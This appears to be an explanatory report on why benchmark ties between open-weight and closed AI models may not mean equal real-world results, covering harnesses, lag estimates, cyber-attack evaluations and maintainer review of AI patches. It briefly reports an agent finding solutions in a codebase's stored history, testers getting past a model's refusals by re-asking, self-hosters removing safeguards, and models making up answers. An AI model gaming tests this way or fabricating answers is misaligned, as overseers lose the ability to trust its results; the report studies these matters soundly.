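# Why matching a model on benchmarks may not mean matching it in real-world use

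## What a benchmark score covers and what real-world use adds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Developers, buyers and governments use benchmarks to compare artificial intelligence (AI) models. Two models have reached benchmark parity when they score the same, within measurement error, on the same test under the same conditions. Forecasters often infer from parity that the two models can do the same things in the world. This inference matters most when the newcomer is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because its parameters are available. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns input into output. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. If an open-weight model can do whatever the best closed model does, anyone with the hardware to run it has the same capabilities.

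Benchmark ties between models are no longer rare. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote between pairs of answers.

### One model, two assessments

Another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, came out in June 2026 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Databricks, an American data-software company, tested whether its engineers could use GLM-5.2 in place of Opus 4.8, a closed model from Anthropic. Its staff built the test from code changes that their colleagues had recently written and merged. For each change, they wrote an instruction based on its purpose, hid its software tests, let the AI do the work, and then ran the hidden tests. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues reported in *Benchmarking Coding Agents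 on Databricks’ Multi-Million Line Codebase* that GLM-5.2 was "statistically tied" with Opus 4.8 on quality and cost $1.28 per task, compared with $1.94 for Opus 4.8. They concluded that it was time to start using GLM-5.2 for everyday coding. Coinbase and Lindy made similar switches, according to The Decoder's *Databricks makes Chinese open-source model GLM 5.2 its default coding engine*.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Z.ai had placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall capabilities level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older. The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 varied by test. They were essentially tied on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 percent. On PortBench,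 a private test in which the AI rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7.

Both assessments can be right because they informed different decisions. Databricks needed to know whether its own engineers would lose anything by switching models when working in its own code, and it could measure that fairly directly. A government has to consider everyone who might download the model, with whatever tools, skills and purposes they have, and no test can sample all of those.

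### Model, harness, agent, elicitation

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (Hugging Face, 2026) explains that a model on its own keeps no memory between calls, and that it can write a request to run a program or search the web but needs other software to carry the request out. That software, called the harness, gives the model its instructions, tools, memory and checks, calls it repeatedly, and decides when to stop. Many writers call it a scaffold. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that can work through a job in many steps. Commercial products include further parts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

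Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains how testers score an agent. A task has defined inputs and success criteria. Each attempt at it is a trial, and a grader (often a program) checks the outcome. For a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, whatever the agent told the customer. Results vary between trials, so testers run several. A score's rerun noise is how much it changes when testers repeat the same test with nothing altered. If two models' scores differ by less than that, the difference is not evidence that one model is better.

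Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort and computing time that testers put into getting the best performance out of a model through prompts, tools and fine-tuning (extra training for a particular use). CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt recommended by Z.ai that does little more than specify the answer format. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10 percent lower. Since the model was the same in both cases, a score is better read as the performance a tester obtained than as a measure of the model's underlying ability.

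### Four inputs to a result

It helps to write the result of using AI for some job as a function:

result = f(model, harness, operator, environment)

The operator is the person who sets the task, notices when the work goes wrong and judges the result. The environment is the job and the place where it happens, including the files and systems involved, the standard the work must meet, and the records that accumulate there. The two most important kinds of record are usage feedback and operational telemetry. Usage feedback is what a developer learns from users' ratings, corrections and retries, and from which outputs they accept or reject. Operational telemetry is the logs, alerts and error reports from a working system. Deployment factors are everything apart from the model that affects results in use: the harness, the feedback, the telemetry, and the operators and their experience.

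Testers vary the model and either fix the other inputs or leave them out. CAISI ran most of its agent tests with one simple harness from the Inspect testing software and capped how much text a model could read and write on each task. The agency notes that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing reported software bugs, tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. The tests had no operator, and nobody returned an agent's work with comments, a limitation of coding benchmarks that METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) stresses. The environment was a sealed copy, with no live users and no history of earlier attempts.

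CAISI also had certain safeguards on the closed models switched off, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. The public gets those models with the safeguards on, so the way a model is deployed can lower its performance as well as raise it.

Holding everything else constant is a sound way to compare models, but the results can mislead readers who forget what the testers held constant. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that published scores depend on both the model and the harness but usually appear under the model's name alone. For the same reason, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, recommends reading each score as the result of a model paired with a harness.

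### Why equal scores may not mean equal results

If two models tie on a benchmark but one does worse in real-world use, there are three possible reasons. People who argue about benchmarks often fail to distinguish them.

A benchmark score may overstate or understate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues describe data contamination, in which a developer has trained a model on the questions later used to test it, so the score partly reflects memory. Databricks found a related problem after a few early scores looked too good. Its engineers discovered that an agent could find the correct solution in the code's stored history, so they blocked access to that history. Weak elicitation, by contrast, produces a score that is too low.

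A benchmark score can be accurate even when the test differs from the job the model will do. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Databricks built its own benchmark partly because its staff found that public test results did not represent its code, which spans more than ten programming languages. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, is drafting guidance on automated benchmarks and expects benchmark results to inform purchasing decisions. But NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

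The remaining possibility, and the only one that concerns what surrounds the model, is that the models are deployed under different conditions. Even if the test is accurate and relevant and the models are equally good, one may work inside a better harness, with better records, for people who know how to use it.

Two drivers with the same test mark can perform differently at work for reasons that are easy to confuse. Suppose Marta and Tom pass their driving test with the same mark and go to work for two parcel companies. A month later, Tom delivers 120 parcels a day and Marta 90. Perhaps Marta had practised on the examiner's route, so her mark overstated her ability. Perhaps the mark was fair, but the test didn't include finding house numbers in the dark, which she does badly. Or perhaps she drives as well as Tom at everything the job requires, but his company gave him route-planning software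 and ten years of notes on which doorbells work, while hers gave her a paper map. Marta's manager says that real life is harder than the test, but that fits all three explanations and so doesn't help the manager choose a remedy. More driving lessons, for example, wouldn't help if the problem is the map. The manager would learn more by having the two drivers swap vans, software and rounds for a week. If Marta still delivers fewer parcels than Tom, the cause is her driving. If Tom now delivers fewer, the cause is the equipment or the round.

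The same swap works for models. Call the leading model A and the follower B, and write D<sub>A</sub> and D<sub>B</sub> for the deployment factors that each has in practice. For one and the same job:

f(A, D<sub>A</sub>) − f(B, D<sub>B</sub>) = [f(A, D<sub>A</sub>) − f(B, D<sub>A</sub>)] + [f(B, D<sub>A</sub>) − f(B, D<sub>B</sub>)]

The left-hand bracket compares the two models in the leader's surroundings. A gap there means the benchmark missed a difference between the models, because it measured them inaccurately or because it tested the wrong thing. The right-hand bracket compares model B in different surroundings. Equal benchmark scores are evidence about the left-hand bracket only to the extent that the test resembles the job, and they provide no evidence about the right-hand bracket.

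The two parts of the split are less separate than the algebra suggests. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, notes that a developer may have trained its model on particular conventions for using tools, so a harness can suit one model and hamper another. If the swap had put both models in the follower's surroundings, the two brackets could have had different sizes.

### The argument from deployment

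Someone who doubts that parity on tests carries over into use can argue in four steps:

1. Results depend on deployment factors as well as on the model.
2. Leading developers and their customers have more of these factors.
3. The factors are slow or costly to copy.
4. So a model that ties with a leading one on tests will achieve less in use.

Few people would deny the weak form of the opening premise, that success with AI depends on the task and on the user's skill, as Bengio and colleagues observe. The argument also requires the harness, the operators and the records to affect results enough to matter beside the differences between models, and researchers dispute how much even the harness contributes. To refute the premise, they would have to hold a model fixed, vary these three factors across the range found in practice, and find that results barely change. The premise would also fail for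 future models if the effect shrank towards nothing as models improved. *ShellBench* (2026), which compares the spread between models with the spread between harnesses, is an example of the evidence required.

The claim about who has more of these factors treats developers and their customers as one group, though their interests can differ. A developer collects usage feedback through its own service, while the customer has the code, the staff and often the logs. Databricks recorded its engineers' exchanges with coding tools through its own gateway, and it keeps those records and engineers when it replaces Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.2. For a customer like that, the argument gives little reason to expect worse results from the switch. The argument looks stronger for developers, because those who release open weights can't see much of how their models are used. CAISI, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its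 own servers, which left Z.ai no usage records to learn from. A count could refute the premise by showing that the people who use the follower models have harnesses, records and skilled operators as good as those around the leading models.

Teams can copy some factors quickly and others only slowly. Anyone can copy a prompt in seconds. Hugging Face notes that some harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, are tightly coupled to their maker's models, while others accept any model. According to Anthropic, teams that have built their own tests can move to a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of work. An analyst's experience of one network takes far longer to acquire. The premise would be wrong if ordinary teams, given a model with a tied benchmark score and public tools, matched the leaders' results soon after the model's release. The time needed for copying is best compared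 with the lag, the number of months between a leading model reaching a score and a following model reaching it. If a team uses those months to build its harness and train its staff on older models, copying may add no delay at all.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion needs further support. How a model is deployed matters little for some jobs, such as answering a self-contained question. On other jobs, a closed model's safeguards may block the work, while a user who hosts an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The most direct refutation would be a trial in which comparable groups of users do the same job, each using one of the models with matching benchmark scores in its typical setup, and get equally good results.

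A model that ties the leader on a benchmark may achieve less than the leader in real-world use. It may still achieve more than its score suggests, because the testers gave it a plain harness, a fixed budget and no human help. A forecaster who lowers their estimate of GLM-5.2 because its users have poorer tools than Anthropic's customers should also consider how much better a skilled team could make it perform than it did in CAISI's tests. There is no reason to expect the two corrections to cancel out.

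## How far behind the matching models are, by different measures

When an open-weight model ties with a closed one, the closed model is usually some months old. Forecasters use this lag to measure how far open-weight models are behind the frontier, meaning the best models available at the time. Estimates published in 2026 range from about two months to about ten, partly because people calculate the lag differently and partly because the tests themselves differ.

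### Starting and stopping the clock

To compute a lag, pick a test and a score s. Start a clock on the day a closed model first reaches s, and stop it on the day an open-weight model does:

lag(s) = t<sub>open</sub>(s) − t<sub>closed</sub>(s)

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 on 20 January 2025. On several benchmarks, o1-preview was the first closed model to pass certain scores and R1 was the first open-weight model to do so, a lag of 130 days, or about 4.3 months.

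The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also estimates a lag of 130 days for R1, using an index that combines many tests. But the lag depends on the tasks. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, found that on its tasks R1 never caught up with the closed reasoning models, and that 11 months after o1-preview, no other open-weight model had caught up yet either.

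The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. On 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its paid service and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Raschka measures to the release of the weights, which puts K3.1 Pro 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach its score. Measuring to the paid service gives 52 days. A company that only wants cheaper answers can use the 52-day figure, but someone who needs a private copy had to wait for the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no open-weight model had scored higher.

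All of these lags are backward-looking. They give the age of the closed models that the best open-weight model now matches. People who plan ahead usually want the forward-looking gap, which is the time until an open-weight model matches today's best closed one. Nobody can measure that until it happens. In Raschka's data for 3 December, K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. A closed model had reached 337 points 93 days earlier, but we don't know when an open-weight model will reach 368. The two gaps can differ widely after a sudden advance by closed models, which leaves the backward-looking lag unchanged but gives open-weight models much further to go.

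### Turning scores into months

Most published lags come from an index, a single number that combines many tests. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months, or seven points on its Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported an average gap of four months, or eight points, since January. Epoch AI reports longer lags on single subjects. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers cybersecurity as of October 2026.

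A small error in points can become a large error in months. Epoch AI gives 149.94 points to GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released in April 2026, and 150.00 to OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored 3.5 points higher, it would have matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released less than five months before it. The confidence interval for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.55 to 157.07. Much of that uncertainty is probably shared by all the models, since their intervals have a similar shape, so the ranking is more certain than the interval suggests. Even so, a change in the gap from three months to four is weak evidence of a trend.

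Two indexes from the same firm can also give different results. Raschka used the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis because the tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. On the Progress Index, Fable 5.1 had reached K3.1 Pro's level two months earlier. Willison reports that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and Fable 5.1 scored 53.

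CAISI, the US testing centre, builds its index with an approach based on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions together. If model i has ability θ<sub>i</sub> and task j has difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, the probability that the model solves the task is

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

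In May 2026, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released that April, and gave it 800 points, compared with 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1260 for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. So on a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. V4 Pro performed most like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

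That eight-month figure averages very uneven results. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, but trailed by 14 to 17 percentage points on a set of hacking puzzles, the program-rewriting test PortBench and the abstract reasoning test ARC-AGI-2. CAISI weights five subjects equally, and a tester who gave mathematics most of the weight would have found almost no lag.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Developers can choose which results to advertise, whereas CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any scores. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a website that tracks open releases on the Intelligence Index, also puts V4 Pro about two months behind (2.2 months), and it puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind.

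### The UK study of cyberattack skills

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more detailed comparison for cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on short tasks and long simulated attacks.

Each of the 70 short tasks calls for a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background who is new to security, eight normally require more than ten years' experience, and the other 44 fall in between. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months before it. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which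 was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones.

For the long attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it. GLM-5.2 was slightly more efficient than any other model up to step 7, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the leading model in cyber skills even when it was new. V4 Pro therefore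 lags by at least seven months on this range, although AISI's headline figure for the two models is four to seven months.

The ranges resemble a real intrusion more than the short tasks do, but AISI treats them as weaker evidence. It has only a few of them, and when a model stalls, it's unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for that step or failed to keep track of a long task. The ranges also had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Finishing one therefore doesn't show that a model could break into a defended network, and a lag measured on the ranges might be longer or shorter on a network where stealth matters.

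The lag may also be shorter than measured, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Refusals barely affected the results. V4 Pro sometimes declined reverse-engineering tasks (working out how a program functions from its compiled form), but the testers got past this by asking again.

At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI set the same token limits for every model, but for the price of one Opus run on the range, someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times. Repeated runs would probably shorten a model's lag on tasks it sometimes completes,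 but they won't help with a step it can never complete.

AISI had previously found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed. AISI warned against assuming that this trend would continue. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber skills it had ever seen, and no open-weight model in the study came close to them.

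### Did open-weight models catch up with the spring advance?

Kimi K3 tied with a leading closed model in Arena's public vote, but by Raschka's count it was 95 days behind on general tests when its weights came out. It also trailed the strongest models on cyber tests, a gap that voters comparing two chat answers would not see. The British and American institutes tested its cyber skills together in July 2026, though the way the model was hosted restricted them to a few tests. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32 in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The institutes also tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing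 on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

By autumn the gap had narrowed. Five months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that it too was strong at building complete attacks on its own. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted this, so outside measurements are useful. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and Barry estimated that it was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

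The British institute then tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger defences. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it matched a closed model from June 2026, a lag of about five months counting to the release of its weights in November. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed broadly the same. So the spring advance did not open a lasting gap, although that had been uncertain from the July figures.

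K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind on general tests. Moonshot may have caused part of the difference. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the company's account of measuring the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reducing it before releasing the weights. A model can therefore lag because its developer chose to limit it, as well as because the developer could not make it more capable.

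### The same two models, measured differently

The table keeps the models the same so that the lags are easier to compare. It gives the months between each open-weight model's release and the release of the closed model it matched.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | about 2 (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) | 2 or less, coding only (between Opus 4.7 and 4.8) |
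| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 (Sonnet 4.6) | 3.4 (GPT-5.4) |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 (Opus 4.5) | 4 (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| AISI, simulated network attack | at least 7 (below Sonnet 4.5) | just under 7 (Opus 4.5) |
| CAISI, all subjects | about 8 (GPT-5) | about 6 (GPT-5.2) |

The longest estimate of V4 Pro's lag is about four times the shortest. The model is the same in every row, so the differences come from the tests and how people ran them. The results agree well when the tests are alike. For example, CAISI separately matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to those of Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its short tasks.

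Some tests have become too easy to reveal a lag. On the science test GPQA Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90 percent, Opus 4.6 scored 91 and GPT-5.5 scored 96. Models that differ greatly on other measures get similar high scores on these tests, so an index that includes many of them will make trailing models look close to the leaders. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* deals with this by dividing the history of language models into eras and judging each era by the benchmarks that mattered then.

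The choice of tests also affects whether the lag appears to be shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, it peaked at almost ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI's cyber lag fell and then held steady. All these trends are based on only a few releases. Of the 324 open models that *How far behind is open-source AI?* tracks, only 23 beat every open model before them. A single release can cut the lag in half, as R1 did when it came out less than four weeks after V3 with a lag of 4.3 months.

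### Public tests, private tests and their errors

Anyone can read the questions on a public benchmark, while the owner of a private one withholds them. An analysis of about 110 threshold crossings on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, found that open-weight models lagged by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. The analysis used thresholds about five percentage points apart, timed each crossing, and assigned the resulting gap to the date of the open-weight model's release. It excluded a crossing if a model missing from the data would probably have reached the threshold earlier.

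This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's, even from the same scores. Suppose closed models reach 40 percent on a test in March and 50 percent in June, and the best open-weight score jumps from 35 to 50 percent in October. Raschka would count only the lag at 50 percent, which is four months. Counting every threshold also includes the seven-month lag at 40 percent, so the average is five and a half months. But the same method produced both the public and the private figures, so it can't explain the difference between them.

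Contamination might distort the measured lag. A contaminated model reaches the threshold too early, which makes the lag look too short if the model is open-weight and too long if it is closed. Both kinds of contamination happen. OpenAI had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the eight private tests, and closed models may have been exposed to ARC-AGI questions when testers sent them through the developers' services. These leaks would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is.

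A developer can also prepare a model for a test without seeing its questions, by training it on many similar tasks. The model's test scores then rise faster than its ability on other work. If open-weight developers do this more than closed laboratories, benchmarks understate how far open-weight models lag. Keeping the questions secret only partly prevents this, because a developer who knows the format can still train for it.

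Hosting, by contrast, can make the lag look too long, mostly on private tests. The owner of a private test doesn't want to send its questions to a Chinese developer's servers, where the developer could keep them, so the owner often runs the open-weight model through another company that promises to store nothing. That company may serve the model with subtle faults that lower its score. So part of the difference between four to six months and eight to ten may come from public figures that are too low, and part from private figures that are too high.

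Bad hosting by outside companies can't fully explain the gap, because V4 Pro still came out eight months behind when CAISI ran it on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 the same way, using a compressed version that appears to be what Z.ai itself serves to users. It reproduced the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond for both models, and a mathematics score for GLM-5.2. This check is less reassuring for long jobs, since a model can answer short science questions correctly and still have a fault that appears only after hours of work.

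On the private PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly below the older V4 Pro's 43.8 and well below the 60 that CAISI recorded for Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-BenchVerified, GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than V4 Pro. This pattern is consistent with progress on public coding tests carrying over only partly to unfamiliar work, although the two benchmarks also involve different tasks.

Luck also makes the lag look longer. The first model to pass a threshold has often scored better than it would on average, and testers usually try more closed models than open ones, so closed models have more chances at an early lucky score.

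For work unlike the public tests, CAISI's gap of six to eight months seems a better starting point than the two or three months from the Artificial Analysis indexes, because CAISI fixed its tests in advance, kept some private and controlled the hosting. But its figures date from May and July 2026, and K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap since.

### Models nobody outside has tested

All these comparisons leave out models that developers keep to themselves. They measure each lag from the date a closed model becomes available to outsiders, but as Raschka points out, the laboratory may have reached the same score earlier with a private model. Every lag is therefore too short as a measure of the distance to the laboratories' best work. Comparisons can also differ in whether they count limited releases. CAISI's tables include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first offered only to selected defenders,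 but a comparison confined to publicly available models would exclude it. The makers of open-weight models also hold models back, as Moonshot did for 12 days with K3.1 Pro's weights. Outsiders can't tell how far the two kinds of delay offset each other.

None of these figures measures the lag in real work. The 17-benchmark analysis suggests that this lag is larger than the lag on private tests, because closed laboratories probably have more varied training data, get more feedback from business customers, and focus less on benchmark scores. It describes this as speculation with little support in its data. Databricks' test on its own code is a counterexample, because GLM-5.2 tied there with a newer closed model than any that CAISI or AISI found it to match overall.

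## Why equal test scores can hide unequal work

Databricks compared GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 using hidden software tests and found them tied. An engineer reviewing a code change wants it to pass the tests, but she also has to decide whether to put it into a product that her colleagues must read and maintain for years. Automatic tests check only what their author thought to check. Two models can therefore pass equally often even though people would accept more of one model's work than the other's.

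### Tests passed and patches accepted

SWE-bench Verified has 500 bug reports from twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). A grading program then runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. Brand and Denain (2025) note in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that an experienced engineer could fix about 90 percent of the bugs in under an hour, and that a patch can pass every test and still introduce a new bug.

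In a real project, the maintainers (the people responsible for the code) decide whether to merge a patch into the main version. In March 2026, METR published a study comparing maintainers' decisions with the grading program's results. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models (GPT-5 and four versions of Claude) without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

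METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automatic tests. To check this assumption, it showed maintainers 31 failing patches for 27 bug reports, and found only one report for which a valid fix had failed the tests.

Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also measured how often they accept work that is known to be good enough. It mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that baseline. For a model whose patches the maintainers would accept on 34 percent of bug reports, the adjusted rate is

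34 / 68 = 50 percent

so the model did half as well as the human patches. The automatic scores needed no adjustment, because every human patch passed the tests.

Maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 35 percentage points below the automatic scores, or 24 points below after adjustment. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on a little under 60 percent of the bug reports, and that maintainers would have accepted its patch on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after adjustment.

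Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul, interviewed in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), attributes many of the rejections to maintainers' personal opinions about style. The human baseline partly answers this objection, because the same maintainers accepted two-thirds of the human patches, though they may have recognised some of those from their own projects. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. When it counted every patch rated above 80 percent as a success, about 85 percent of the human patches passed, but the models' scores were still roughly half their automated test scores.

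The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's standards; damage to other parts of the program; and failure to fix the reported problem. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, the last reason accounted for a meaningful share of the rejections, even though all those patches had passed the tests.

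METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the problems. It used only one harness, and the maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally have. All five models are more than a year old, so the 24-point gap may not apply to current ones.

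### When a discount matters for parity

If people accept only some of the work that passes a test, a forecaster should discount the test score. Write s for the share of tasks on which a model passes and a for the share of its passing work that people accept:

accepted work = s × a

Two models with the same benchmark score end up with the same number of accepted patches only if maintainers accept the same share of each model's passing patches. LeadDev reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of the passing patches, depending on the model. Suppose two models each pass 60 tasks out of 100. If maintainers reject half of each model's passing patches, both end up with 30 accepted. If they reject half of one model's and two-thirds of the other's, the first has 30 accepted and the second has 20.

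If benchmark scores overstate two models' usefulness by the same amount, that matters when estimating how much work either model can do. It does little to weaken the inference that models with equal scores are equally useful, especially when that inference starts from what the leading model has achieved in use. If companies already fix bugs with a closed model, their results already reflect the patches they threw away. An open-weight model with the same score, overstated by the same amount, should do as well for them.

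Two models in METR's data had nearly equal test scores but may differ more in how often maintainers would accept their work. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of 95 bug reports and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Based on the automatic tests, the horizons were 39 minutes for GPT-5 and 50 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, but based on the maintainers' decisions, they were 2 minutes and 8 minutes.

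That fourfold difference is uncertain. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into broad time bands, and both 2 and 8 minutes fall inside the shortest band, so METR had to extrapolate. With only about 60 reviewed patches per model, the difference between two acceptance rates also has a standard error of around nine percentage points. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches make it credible that GPT-5 had the larger discount, but the study doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much larger.

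Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, argues that fast progress soon closes gaps of this kind. According to The Decoder, he thinks AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that rate, Sonnet 4.5's 8 minutes would grow to 50 in about 8 to 16 months. This is a good reason not to treat the discount that models share as permanent. But it doesn't resolve a discount that differs between models, because the ratio between two models stays the same if both improve at that rate.

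The gap between passing tests and being accepted by maintainers also depends on who reviews the patches. After adjustment, it was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the large gap there may reflect one strict person, but many people who use AI at work also have to satisfy one particular reviewer.

### Ties on a checklist

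Similar differences appear in office work. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes a private test of 91 tasks in which models work through simulated business projects, producing spreadsheets, presentations and memos. A checklist records whether each piece of work meets specific requirements. The firm also compares the work with another model's, separately for analytical quality and presentation, and combines all three results into an Elo rating, a scale originally used in chess.

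Three closed models have almost the same checklist score. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 61.8 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, 61.5 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for Claude Opus 5.5. Their Elo ratings are 1611, 1669 and 1800. On the usual Elo scale, Claude Opus 5.5's 189-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon means winning about three comparisons for every one lost. Since the checklist scores are so close, nearly all of that lead must come from the comparisons of quality.

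Open-weight models don't necessarily get the larger discount. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 roughly matched on Artificial Analysis' general indexes, and they are also level on this test, with Elo ratings of 1672, so their tie holds up when quality counts. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, are both closed models from leading American developers. The possibility of an unequal discount is therefore a reason to be less certain about any tie, but not by itself a reason to rate the open-weight model lower.

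### What a model does when it doesn't know

Tests of factual knowledge usually count correct answers and treat a wrong answer the same as no answer. As Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out, this rewards models for attempting every question. Two models may therefore get equal scores even though one declines to answer the questions it can't get right and the other makes up answers to them.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures this separately with what the firm calls a hallucination rate:

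hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

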